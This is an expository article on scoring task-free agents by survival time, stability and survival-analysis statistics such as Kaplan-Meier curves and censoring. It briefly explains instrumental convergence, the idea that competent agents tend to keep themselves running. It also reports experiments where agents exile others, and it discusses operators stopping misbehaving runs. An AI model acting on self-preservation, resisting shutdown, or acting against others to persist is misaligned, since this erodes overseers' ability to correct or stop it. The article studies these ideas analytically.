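# Evaluating open-ended agents by survival time and behavioural stability when no task reward is defined

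## Agents without an assigned task, and why they are hard to score

An artificial agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers usually evaluate one by giving it a task and counting how often it succeeds. Some agents run without a task, including the simulated organisms of artificial-life research, learning agents that explore out of built-in curiosity, and language-model agents that an operator leaves running. These runs have no successes to count, so evaluators instead measure how long the agent keeps going, whether it keeps interacting with its surroundings, and how steady its behaviour is.

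In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran language models in a loop that called the model again after each response and fed its last output back to it. The model could only keep notes in a persistent memory and send messages to a human operator, who answered only when addressed. The instructions at the start of every cycle included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each and stopped every run after ten cycles.

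In one run, OpenAI's o3 explored ant colonies. It sketched a routing algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repelling "negative pheromone", derived equations for a toy version with two paths, and wrote a Python simulation. It could not run the code, but found four bugs by tracing it in text. In another run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness, and ended with the idea that a finite conversation gains meaning from being finite.

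The set-up gives no way to tell which of the two runs went better. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into seven that built projects, four that experimented on their own behaviour and seven that philosophised about their own nature, but these categories describe the runs without grading them. The average number of messages to the operator per run ranged from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, but nobody can say whether a good run has many messages or few. Run length could not separate them either, because he had fixed it at ten cycles.

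### Rewards, objectives and measures

An extrinsic reward is a score the designer sets for how well the agent does an assigned task, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze. An intrinsic objective is a quantity the agent computes from its own experience, without reference to an assigned task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction: the agent may compute the objective only from what it observes during its lifetime, not from hidden facts about the environment. A simple example is a novelty bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a place, regardless of whether the place is useful. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

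A motivation that arises inside an agent can still be extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes hunger as extrinsic because the outcome that matters, food, comes from the environment. Similarly, a robot's battery gauge is internal, but if the designer rewards the robot for staying charged, staying charged is its task.

A task-free agent runs without an assigned goal and chooses what to do. To evaluate it, people use proxy measures, which are things they can measure in place of what they want to know. For example, a school might count library loans as a proxy for how well its pupils read. It could check that proxy against a criterion measure, an independent measure such as a separate reading test. For agents, survival time (roughly, how long the agent keeps meeting the condition for still running) is a proxy. A criterion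 measure would be an independent test of what the agent can do or how safely it does it.

Researchers use "without a task" for several different absences, and they leave the evaluator in quite different positions.

Some agents go without a task reward only in the first phase of training, so they can later be scored in the ordinary way. In *OPEn* (2021), a simulated physics world, agents explored for up to 2 million interactions with no task. The experimenters then trained them further on specific tasks with extrinsic rewards, such as one point for hitting a yellow ball, and tested every agent on the same 100 random puzzles per task.

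Evaluators sometimes have a scale for measuring progress even when the prompt gives the agent no goal. The language-model agents in *OpenKAGE* (2026) spend 30 days in a game world and set their own goal each day. The experimenters recorded whether each agent survived and how far it got through the game's progression. They found that 29 of 30 agents running an older system, Voyager, never got past iron tools.

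The reward can also be missing at evaluation when the goal is explicit. A prompt that asks an agent for a moving poem states a goal, but there is no function to score the result. Szeider's runs had neither a stated goal nor a scoring function. The models had still been trained with rewards, as companies train commercial language models extensively on rewarded answers, and Szeider reads the project-building of GPT-5 and o3 as a sign of a trained bias toward completing tasks. Agents are hard to score because the reward is missing at evaluation, regardless of how they were trained.

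### Why a success rate does not work

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists what a success rate requires: a set of tasks numbered 1 to N, a record of what the agent did on each, and a verifier that returns sᵢ = 1 for success on task i and 0 for failure. The success rate is (s₁ + … + s_N)/N, so an agent that succeeds on 41 of 50 tasks scores 82%. If the agent has no assigned tasks, N is zero and the success rate is undefined.

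An agent that sets its own tasks can be scored by the fraction it completes, but that score depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose agent A sets itself twenty goals about as hard as taking one step to the left and reaches 19, while agent B sets itself twenty goals about as hard as building a bridge and reaches 8. A scores 95% and B scores 40%, mostly because A chose easier goals. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, write that agents that generate their own goals may each follow a completely different curriculum, which can leave no common ground for comparing them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add that the range of possible behaviours can quickly outgrow what an experimenter can handle, which they think may be the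 most interesting thing about such agents. They use proxies instead, such as how much of the environment an agent visits and how well it does on goals held out from its training.

The problem of scoring agents without an assigned task predates computers that learn. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby rejected the suggestion that an animal behaves adaptively if it "responds correctly to a stimulus". He objected that this presupposes an experimenter who delivers the stimulus, so it cannot apply to an animal living freely, and that "correctly" means only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

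*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) argues that open-ended autonomy calls for measures of behavioural quality as well as task completion. It gives each agent a persona with stated value preferences and scores the agent's conduct against them. This is a reasonable design, but the persona supplies the scoring standard that a task would otherwise provide.

An operator who leaves an agent idle between jobs still wants to know what it could do if somebody needed it (competence), whether it would behave the same way tomorrow (reliability), what damage it might cause (safety), and whether a rival agent would be the better choice. Survival and stability are attractive measures because evaluators can apply them to a run with no task, but they may not answer any of these questions. Survival can stand in for task success only if it ranks agents in roughly the same order, so that an agent that outlasts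 another usually also does better on the criterion measure. Three arguments support expecting this, but each depends on conditions that are left out when it is stated briefly.

### Survival as a precondition of achievement

Most things worth achieving take time, and an agent can achieve them only while it is running. Let p be the probability that an agent runs long enough to reach a given goal, and q the probability that it reaches the goal if it runs that long. Its chance of success is p × q, which cannot exceed p. For example, an agent that lasts long enough in 30% of its runs can succeed in at most 30% of them.

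An agent's survival rate limits its overall success rate, but it doesn't reliably show which agent succeeds more often. Say agent A lasts long enough in 90% of runs and succeeds in 20% of those, while agent B lasts in 60% and succeeds in half of those. A's overall success rate is 18% and B's is 30%, so ranking by survival puts the wrong agent first. For survival to rank agents correctly, q (the success rate among runs that last long enough) must be about equal across agents or rise with p (the share of runs that last). That is plausible where dying is the main way to fail, but much less so where progress means taking risks. In *OpenKAGE*, as agents learned to handle recurring threats, the remaining deaths shifted toward the hazards of deeper exploration. This is one game and one generated world, but there the agents that explore furthest face dangers that more cautious agents never meet.

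The argument also applies to stability, because an agent that drops every plan after one cycle cannot finish a project that takes ten. It holds only if success depends more on persistence than on changing an approach that is failing.

Ashby saw that survival alone establishes little. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he imagined an observer who merges all of a machine's states into one. This observer can report only the machine's persistence, which Ashby called "the most rudimentary property of a machine".

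### Natural selection as a precedent

Organisms evolved the ability to build nests, hunt in packs and do algebra without being assigned a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the premise that nature defines no reward function, so evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how evolution changes, across generations, the internal reward function that determines what an animal learns during its life. A reward function is aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the animal's fitness. If differences in survival were enough to build competence this way, differences in survival among artificial agents ought to reveal competence too.

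Colas and colleagues describe evolution as maximising reproductive success, which can differ from long life, so the premise that selection worked "through survival alone" is too strong. A creature that lives two years and leaves four offspring has more reproductive success than one that lives ten years and leaves one. Selection also acts on populations over many generations, whereas an evaluator typically has a handful of runs of a single agent. Survival is also weak evidence of cleverness, since an oak outlives a crow.

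So the precedent supports the measure only under fairly demanding conditions. The surroundings must pose threats that the agent can escape only by using the abilities the evaluator cares about; otherwise it can survive without them, as the oak does. The run must also be long enough for knowledge to improve survival. Sigaud and colleagues report a biological account in which hunger and similar drives bring in resources of immediate use, while curiosity gathers knowledge and skills that raise fitness only later. In a short run, exploring can lower a curious agent's score, and the run ends before what the agent has learned can raise it.

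Natural selection has produced bodies that keep their temperature and blood chemistry steady. The same precedent therefore supports valuing internal stability, but not unvarying behaviour, which is often fatal when conditions change.

### Most goals require staying in operation

A third argument, from AI-safety researchers, is called instrumental convergence. An agent can usually do more towards its goal, whether that is proving theorems or collecting stamps, if it keeps functioning. A competent agent should therefore tend to keep itself running, even when survival is not its goal. This argument looks ideal for task-free agents because the evaluator doesn't need to know what the goal is.

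The argument is that competence leads to survival, but an evaluator has to infer competence from survival. How reliable that inference is depends on how often incompetent agents survive. Suppose half of a batch of 100 agents are competent and 90% of these survive the run. If the environment is harsh and only 10% of the incompetent agents survive, 45 of the 50 survivors are competent, or 90%. If the environment is mild and 80% of the incompetent agents survive, 45 of the 85 survivors are competent, or about 53%. In the mild environment, seeing an agent survive raises the evaluator's confidence that it is competent by only about three percentage points, from 50%.

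The agent must also have goals that extend beyond the present moment, and its behaviour must respond to the fact that stopping would frustrate them. Szeider found no sign of this in his 18 runs, in which no model tried to persist past the end of its session or asked for more capabilities. This is weak evidence, because the models had no tool for prolonging a run and were told in the prompt that the system would call them again after each response. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a task-free language model is trying to keep itself running. Often the harness, the software around the model, keeps it running, and the length of the run then reflects the harness.

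Stable behaviour also does not reliably show that an agent has a goal, even though an agent with a lasting goal should pursue it steadily. Ashby's counterexample was a pendulum. Whenever it is pushed, a force pulls it back toward the centre, so in his sense it behaves as if it sought a goal.

### Where the measures come from

Using survival as a standard of good behaviour goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby started from the physiologist Walter Cannon's notion of homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state. One of his examples is blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it drops below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver releases sugar, and when it climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin. Ashby drew on cases like this to replace the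 idea of a correct response with that of adaptive behaviour, which keeps the essential variables, the quantities on which life depends, within physiological limits. By this standard, a kitten that walks into a fire does not behave adaptively, but an experienced cat does when it moves closer as the fire dies down and away as it flares.

Ashby had built a machine on these lines in 1948. His homeostat consisted of four connected units, each with a magnet on top, and when something disturbed it, it changed its own configuration until it settled again. In his 1956 textbook, he formally connected survival with stability. If M₁ to M_k are the states in which a mouse is alive, the mouse always survives a dangerous operation C if C turns each of those states into a state in the same set. Ashby noted that this is exactly what it means for a set of states to be stable. He applied stability to the essential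 variables and insisted that it does not imply rigidity. A cat's skin temperature, for example, stays steady because the cat keeps moving. Evaluators of present-day agents use "behavioural stability" to mean how little the behaviour itself changes over a run in some stated respect, so the cat would score poorly on that measure.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulation, shifted evaluation from single machines to populations. Sigaud and colleagues trace the interest in open-endedness to work in the early 1990s on evolving the behaviour of artificial animals, and then to debates around 2000 about why simulated evolution kept settling into fixed points or cycles. Researchers came to ask under what conditions an evolving system keeps producing novel forms. Survival still decided which organisms reproduced, but researchers had begun to judge the whole system by its novelty.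 Evolutionary reinforcement learning, a line of work from 1991, combined selection with learning. Evolution set the starting weights of two neural networks in each organism, one that chose actions and one that evaluated them, so offspring inherited something like preferences.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, developed intrinsic objectives separately. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity mechanisms in 1990 and 1991, but they received little notice at first. In the 2000s, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others turned psychologists' accounts of play and exploration into algorithms. Colas and colleagues divide the resulting objectives into two kinds, neither of which explicitly rewards survival. Knowledge objectives reward surprise, novelty or information gained, and competence objectives reward an agent for reaching goals it has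 set itself.

In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) objected that almost all earlier work on surviving agents relied on hand-made rewards that did not guarantee survival behaviour. He replaced these rewards with an "alive flag", equal to 1 while the agent lives and 0 once it is dead. From this he derived a reward for each step, the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step. If the probability is 0.99 at every step, each step contributes about −0.01005, a hundred steps sum to −1.005, and the chance of surviving all hundred is e^(−1.005) ≈ 0.37. When the probabilities vary from one possible course of events to another, raising the average of these sums raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability. An agent trained on this reward has survival as its assigned task, so its survival time is an ordinary performance score.

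## Deciding what counts as survival

An evaluator who reports how long an agent survived has to decide first which states count as surviving. Call the set of those states K, and let s_t be the state of the agent and its surroundings at time t. The survival time is

T = min {t : s_t is not in K},

the first time at which the state lies outside K. The rule for belonging to K is the viability condition. For a robot it might be "charge above zero", and a robot whose charge first reaches zero at step 340 then has T = 340, even if somebody recharges it at step 350. An evaluator who stops watching at step 300 learns only that T is more than 300, which statisticians call censoring.

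An agent whose state is in K is alive now, but it may already be too late to save it. Viability theory, the mathematics of systems under constraints, therefore defines a smaller set called the viability kernel, which contains the states from which at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can keep the system in K indefinitely. Suppose the robot uses one unit of charge per step, has 20 units left and is 8 steps from its charger. It can reach the charger alive as long as it has more units of charge than steps to go. If it walks directly away for 6 steps, it has 14 units left and is 14 steps from the charger, so it has left the kernel, although it can keep moving until step 20. An evaluator who stops the run at step 10 will record it as alive, just as they would a robot parked beside the charger.

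*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a hospital patient is certain to have a bad outcome, whatever the doctors do. Agents can reach dead-ends too, so the mistake that kills an agent may come long before its last few actions.

### Survival as a probability

The kernel is all or nothing. If every step carries even a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, no policy can guarantee survival for ever, and a kernel that requires a guarantee is empty. Some policies would still last much longer than others. Yoshida therefore defines the survival problem as maximising a multi-step survival probability,

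P(A₁ = 1, A₂ = 1, …, A_H = 1 | π),

where A_t is the alive flag at step t, π is the policy and H is the number of steps the evaluator cares about.

The choice of horizon H can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A has a 1% risk of death at every step, and policy B has a 50% risk at the first step and none afterwards. Over 10 steps, A survives with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.50. Over 100 steps, A's survival probability drops to 0.37, while B's stays at 0.50.

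Yoshida also replaced the sharp boundary of K with a survival probability that varies with the agent's condition. His test world is a 3-by-3 grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent's battery level E drops by one point per step and rises by five when the agent eats food. The chance of surviving a step is exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating poison halves it. Without poison, the chance is 1 at a level of 60, 0.90 at 50, 0.41 at 30 and only 0.20 at a full 100. To survive, an agent therefore has to keep its battery near 60 rather than store as much charge as it can.

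His reward, the logarithm of each step's survival probability, doesn't always favour the policy with the best chance of survival. Suppose policy A is equally likely to give the agent a survival probability of 0.9 or 0.1, which averages to 0.5, while policy B always gives it 0.4. The agent is more likely to survive under A, but the average logarithm is −1.20 for A and −0.92 for B, so an agent that maximised the reward would choose B. This happens because the reward penalises gambles more heavily than the survival probability does.

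### What ends a life

Simulated organisms usually die when some internal quantity runs out. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used this rule in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where an agent looks for cows to eat and lakes to drink from while predators pursue it. Starvation and extreme thirst lower its health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Otherwise the episode ends after 100,000 steps, a limit that the agents rarely reached. The reward at each step is

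0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)],

where 5 is half of each maximum and the sign is +1 above 5, −1 below it and 0 at exactly 5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as a reward for keeping all four quantities above half. The formula is more lenient. The agent earns 0.5 when all four are above half, 0.3 when one is below and 0.1 when two are, and the reward turns negative only when three are below.

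ForageWorld has separate boundaries for reward and death, and an evaluator should not confuse them. An agent with food at 2 and health at 1 is doing badly but is still alive. If K required all four quantities to stay above half, survival times would be far shorter. Every agent would count as dead by its first sleep, because ForageWorld allows sleep only when energy is below half.

Other evaluations measure the survival of a shared resource instead of an agent. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts groups of five language-model agents into a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. The survival time m is the last month in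 which the stock is above 5 tons, up to a maximum of 12, and the survival rate is the share of runs with m = 12.

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the stock lasts. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Their survival time is 3 months and their total catch is 160 tons, compared with 600 tons for the group taking 10 each. Piatti and colleagues scored catch, efficiency, equality and over-use separately because they held that no single number could describe the state of such a system.

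Individual agents don't die in GovSim, so survival time m describes the group. Piatti and colleagues showed how much m depends on who is in the group when they added a greedy newcomer to groups of four agents running GPT-4o, the best of the models they tested in 2024. Mean survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, even though the original four agents ran on the same model as before. Because m describes the group, a run with five agents gives one survival time, and counting it five times would exaggerate the evidence.

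In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added individual death to the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units per round and draws on its savings if it catches fewer. If its savings can't cover the difference, it leaves the game permanently. An agent that has 3 units saved and catches 5 per round survives the first round with 1 unit left and dies in the second. The agents can also write laws, vote on them and exile one another.

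In Rehm's harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not for five. Without outside savings, a group of five is then outside the viability kernel if all five must stay alive and active, but it may still be inside if only one must survive. Rehm reports both kinds of survival. His stricter measure requires a group to finish all 12 rounds without anyone starving, but doesn't count exile as a failure.

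Not counting exile as death hides a large difference between two of the experiments. In one, the agents used extended reasoning; in the other, each group started with 100 units in a common treasury. In both, 11 of 40 groups (27.5%) met the stricter standard. All 11 of the extended-reasoning groups had exiled members, while 10 of the 11 treasury groups kept all five agents. If exile counted as death, the scores would be 0% for extended reasoning and 25% for the treasury.

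A software crash is harder to classify, because the fault may lie in the harness or with the company that serves the model. It is safest to record why each run ended. Suppose that of 20 runs, 6 end when energy runs out, 4 end in network failures and 10 reach the time limit. An evaluator would report 10 deaths if the network failures count as deaths, but only 6 if they are treated as censoring. The lower count is more reasonable unless the agent caused the failures, for example by filling its disk.

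### Whether death is final

In most reinforcement learning, when an episode ends, the experimenter resets the agent and its world. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reserves the word "mortal" for agents that face states with no continuation and no outside reset. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines death formally in two ways. In one, the environment stops sending observations, so the agent can never act again. In the other, the agent enters a state it cannot leave and receives the same observation and reward forever. The size of that reward matters because the agent compares it with the value of staying alive. In ForageWorld, for instance, an agent that could never get more than one of its four quantities above half would lose at least 0.1 per step by living, so it would do better to die if the reward after death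 were zero.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent with a single life and tested what resets change. The agent meets a series of partners who make requests. It can stay silent, appeal for protection without answering, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Unless it stays silent, the partner then decides whether to protect it. Health starts at 350 and never rises, and death at zero is permanent. Each harmful event reduces health h by

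b × (2 − h/350) × (1 + noise),

where b is the base damage and the noise averages zero. The same event therefore does almost twice as much damage near death as at full health. Silence has a base damage of 0, an appeal alone 0.25, and either kind of answer 1.75. Every encounter also brings four ageing events with a base damage of 1 each, which the partner's protection cancels. Since every option costs some health, the viability kernel is empty and the only question is how long the agent lasts.

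Chen and Chen took agents that had already learned how their partners respond and continued each one under three rules: damage was permanent, health returned to its starting value after each round, or health never changed. With permanent damage, agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and ways of speaking outlasted agents that ignored these differences by about 1.3 turns in one set of 200 agents and 1.0 in another, over a continuation of at most 40 turns. When health reset, agents that used this knowledge still gained more protection, but they could not survive longer than the others because no agent died.

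The comparison's result is partly true by construction, since restoring health erases earlier damage. The agents under the two non-mortal rules also pursued a different objective, an external score for protection minus effort, so changes in their choices can't be attributed to resetting alone. Even so, if an agent resets after every death, an evaluator should report the time between deaths or the number of deaths per thousand steps, because total running time will mostly reflect when the experimenter stopped the run.

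### Which changes leave the same agent

Long-running language-model agents rarely keep the same process, model, memory and account throughout. Suppose an agent starts on day 0. Its process crashes on day 3, and the operator restarts it with the same memory. On day 6 the operator moves that memory to a newer model, on day 9 somebody deletes the memory, and on day 12 the operator closes the account. The agent survived for 3 days if survival means keeping the same process running, 6 if it means keeping the same model and memory, 9 if it means keeping the memory, and 12 if it means keeping the account.

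Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, defend a version of the nine-day answer. They define the persistent agent by its identity record, memory and "body" (its code, prompts and tools). The model, the harness and the server are replaceable. A restart or a move to another model continues the same agent if these records carry over and an authorised person approves the move. Silently wiping the memory breaks the continuity. In one of their cases, an agent kept its identity, memory and task history through a change of server, a change of chat service and a switch from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude.

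Copying complicates any rule for what counts as survival. If an operator copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same name and past. If one stops on day 5 and the other on day 20, the lineage lasted 20 days, but one copy lasted only 5. Zhao and Zhao allow only one copy at a time to act with authority as the original, so the evaluator has a single lifespan to measure.

Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same way after it changes models. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona, which treated rules as non-negotiable, and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They asked the models to follow workplace rules under pressure in 12 regulated fields. As a baseline, they measured how much two fresh runs of the same model differed.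 Across 5,760 runs, some pairs of models differed by more than this baseline and others did not. Every model said it would comply, so asking the agent whether it was still the same would have missed the changes.

Kang and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so their results don't cover models that inherit notes written by another model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) gives reasons to expect problems in that case too. The new model may read the old notes differently, and a new search system may fail to match its queries to the stored records.

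Whether an agent should count as surviving a change of model depends on who will use the result. An operator who wants to know whether a service will last can count it as the same agent as long as its memory survives. An evaluator comparing models should stop measuring survival time when the model changes. If the operator replaced the model for reasons unrelated to the agent's condition, such as price, the evaluator should record the survival time as censored rather than record a death.

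### The clock and the cost of doing nothing

The unit used to measure survival can also change which agent lasts longer. Suppose agent A survives 2,000 steps, using 300 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2 seconds per step. Agent B survives 800 steps, using 1,500 tokens and 10 seconds per step. A lasts longer in steps, but B lasts longer in tokens (1.2 million versus 600,000) and in clock time (133 minutes versus 67).

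It makes sense to measure survival time in the unit that determines how quickly the threat grows. If hunger rises once per step, steps are the natural unit, because an agent can think for any length of time without getting hungrier. If the agent pays hourly rent for its server, hours are the better unit, because slow thinking uses up money it needs to survive. Simulated days are comparable only if every agent gets the same number of actions per day.

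Evaluators also need to know what happens to a no-op agent, a baseline that does nothing at every step. In Yoshida's grid world, this agent's battery drops steadily from 60, and his formula gives it a median life of about 14 steps. In GovSim, doing nothing has no penalty, so five agents that never fish keep the lake full for all 12 months and get a perfect survival rate. In Rehm's version, an agent that never fishes and has no savings dies in the first round.

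The harm from idleness is less obvious in Chen and Chen's world. Near full health, an agent loses about 4 points in an encounter if it stays silent. If it answers, it loses about 1.75 points when its partner protects it and 5.75 when its partner doesn't. Answering is therefore better than silence only if the partner protects the agent more than about 44% of the time. By their formula, an agent that always stayed silent would last about 61 encounters. All the populations they compared survived the first 60 encounters, which the agents spent learning, but most agents that never spoke would have done so too. The later results are more informative, because the agents then continued for an average of about 28 more encounters.

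If idling uses few enough resources, a no-op agent can outlive a competent forager. Evaluators should therefore run a no-op agent before interpreting any survival time.

### Telling the agent that it can die

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent which somebody switches off and later restarts experiences only a gap. Its history contains no evidence that a stop could be permanent. If such an agent enters a fatal state, its short survival time may reflect ignorance of that danger rather than poor judgement.

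When a language model is told the rules, their wording affects what it does. Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that would permanently remove one named agent, and changed only a short note at the end of the prompt. The share of votes in favour of the voter's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence of framing. Notes that said the removed agent would die lowered support for removing oneself and for removing others. These were single votes on a prepared situation, so the effect over a whole run could be smaller, but evaluators shouldn't pool survival times from runs that describe death differently.

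An instruction such as "stay alive as long as you can" makes survival the assigned task, so the share of runs that reach the time limit becomes an ordinary success rate. Training can also assign the task, as it did for Yoshida's agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each ForageWorld agent for 3 billion steps on a reward they designed around survival, and Chen and Chen's agent chooses actions by their effect on its expected remaining life, so neither is task-free.

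When an agent is told to survive, its survival time measures how well it follows that instruction, so it can't show what the agent would do without one. The agent is still free to decide everything else, such as where to go and whom to talk to, and those choices may be worth studying.

A prompt can state the rules neutrally, such as "your energy falls by one each step and the run ends at zero", without telling the agent to survive. But a model trained to complete tasks may treat any countdown as a problem to solve. Testing the agent both with and without an instruction to survive helps to separate ability from inclination. If 9 of 10 runs reach the limit with the instruction and only 4 of 10 do without it, most of the deaths without it probably happen because the agent isn't trying to survive.

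## Estimating survival time from a set of runs

The share of runs that reach a time limit doesn't reflect how long the other runs lasted, and it changes when the evaluator moves the limit. Evaluators could report average survival time instead, but a plain average is misleading when some agents are still alive at the end.

Suppose an evaluator starts ten independent runs of one agent and plans to watch each for 15 days. The agent dies in five runs, on days 3, 5, 5, 9 and 12. An outage ends another run on day 7, and in the remaining four the agent is still alive on day 15. The mean survival time in the five runs that ended in death is 34/5 = 6.8 days, but this leaves out the four runs that lasted longest. By the same method, an agent that died on day 2 in one run and survived all 15 days in the other nine would score only 2 days.

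The evaluator could instead count every censored run as a death on its last observed day, which gives (34 + 7 + 60)/10 = 10.1 days. This underestimates the average lifespan, because four agents survived past day 15 by an unknown amount. The estimate also depends on the limit. If the evaluator had watched until day 30 and the same four agents were still alive, the average would be 16.1 days.

### Survival curves and hazards

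Medical researchers face the same problem when patients outlive a study, and their methods start from a curve. The survival function,

S(t) = P(T > t),

is the probability that the survival time T is longer than t. The hazard is the risk of dying at a given time for an agent that has lasted until then. When time comes in days or steps, it is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

An agent survives three days by surviving each of them in turn, so S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)). An agent with a hazard of 0.5 on the first day and zero afterwards has S(3) = 0.5. An agent with a hazard of about 0.206 every day has the same S(3), but it is still at risk on day 4, while the first agent may not be.

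The Kaplan–Meier estimator builds the curve from estimated hazards. If n_j runs are under observation just before day t_j and d_j of them die that day, the estimated hazard is d_j/n_j, and the curve is

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − d_j/n_j) over all death days t_j up to t.

For the ten runs, this gives:

| Day | Runs under observation | Deaths | Estimated hazard | Survival curve after that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
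| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.900 × 7/9 = 0.700 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.700 × 5/6 = 0.583 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.583 × 4/5 = 0.467 |

The outage on day 7 does not lower the curve, but it reduces the number of runs under observation from seven to six. The estimator in effect divides the lost run's share among the six that continue, so each later death lowers the curve by 0.7/6 ≈ 0.117 instead of 0.1.

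The curve first falls below one half on day 12, so the estimated median survival time is 12 days. If more than half the agents had still been alive at the end, the data would give no median.

### Restricted mean survival time

An ordinary mean requires the whole curve down to zero. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that researchers can otherwise get one only by extrapolating past their last observation. The restricted mean avoids this by counting survival only up to a stated limit L:

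μ(L) = E[min(T, L)] = the area under S(t) from 0 to L.

The estimated curve is a series of flat steps, so its area is a sum of rectangles:

(3 × 1) + (2 × 0.900) + (4 × 0.700) + (3 × 0.583) + (3 × 0.467) = 10.75 days.

The agent therefore lasted an estimated 10.75 of the first 15 days on average. If the evaluator knew what had happened to the lost run, the restricted mean would be the average of min(T, 15) over the ten runs. That average would be 10.1 days if the agent had died at the moment of the outage and 10.9 if it had lived to day 15. These bounds are close together because only one run was lost, and an evaluator can report them beside the estimate.

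Chance variation between runs matters much more. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives an estimate of the variance,

sum over death days of A_j² × d_j/n_j²,

where A_j is the area under the curve from day t_j to the limit. The areas after days 3, 5, 9 and 12 are 7.75, 5.95, 3.15 and 1.40. The variance is then about 1.83 and the standard error about 1.35 days, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 8.1 to 13.4 days. The formula relies on a normal approximation that is rough with ten runs, but the interval is wide enough to show that a second agent scoring 12 days might be no better than this one.

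### When operators stop a run

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that a censored run would have faced the same later risks as the runs that continued. This is reasonable if a run is cut short because a data centre loses power for reasons unrelated to the agent. It is much less reasonable if operators stop the runs that misbehave, because the censoring is then probably related to how long the agent would have survived. Censoring with this relationship is called informative.

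Coding operator stops as censoring leads to an overestimate of survival when operators stop the runs that are about to fail. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times, for up to 15 days each. Eight runs start to misbehave, and operators stop them on day 6. All eight would otherwise have died on day 10. Of the other twelve, three die on day 10 and nine reach day 15. If the evaluator codes the stops as censoring, the estimated survival curve ends at 9/12, or 0.75. Without the stops, 11 of the 20 runs would have died, and the curve would have ended at 0.45.

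The bias can also go the other way. If the eight agents had been stealing supplies that would have kept them all alive to day 15, the true figure would be 17/20 = 0.85, and 0.75 would be too low. Survival data alone can't show which case applies, because nobody sees how long the stopped agents would have survived. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* makes the same point about patients, who may leave a trial because they are getting worse or because they have recovered.

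Evaluators can still look for warning signs in the events before censoring. *Investigation of the efficacy of the short regimen for rifampicin-resistant TB* reports such a check in a tuberculosis trial. Compared with patients who had no serious adverse events, those who had one had about four times the odds of being censored on the short treatment and about six times on the long one. On the long treatment, censoring was also more likely after a positive bacterial culture, so censoring may have hidden some relapses.

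If operators stop only some of the misbehaving runs, the evaluator can give extra weight to those that continue. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes this method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting. Suppose the operators had picked two of the eight misbehaving agents at random and let them continue. Each would count as four agents. If both then died on day 10, the weighted count would be 11 deaths among 20 agents, which gives the correct survival estimate of 0.45. The method fails if the operators stop every misbehaving run, because there are none left to weight. Evaluators could therefore leave a few misbehaving runs, chosen at random, running where a sealed test environment makes this safe.

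They also have to decide what a stop counts as. Each coding answers a different question about the 20 runs:

| Coding of a stop | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring | How long would agents last if nobody stopped them? | 75% survive to day 15; restricted mean 13.75 days |
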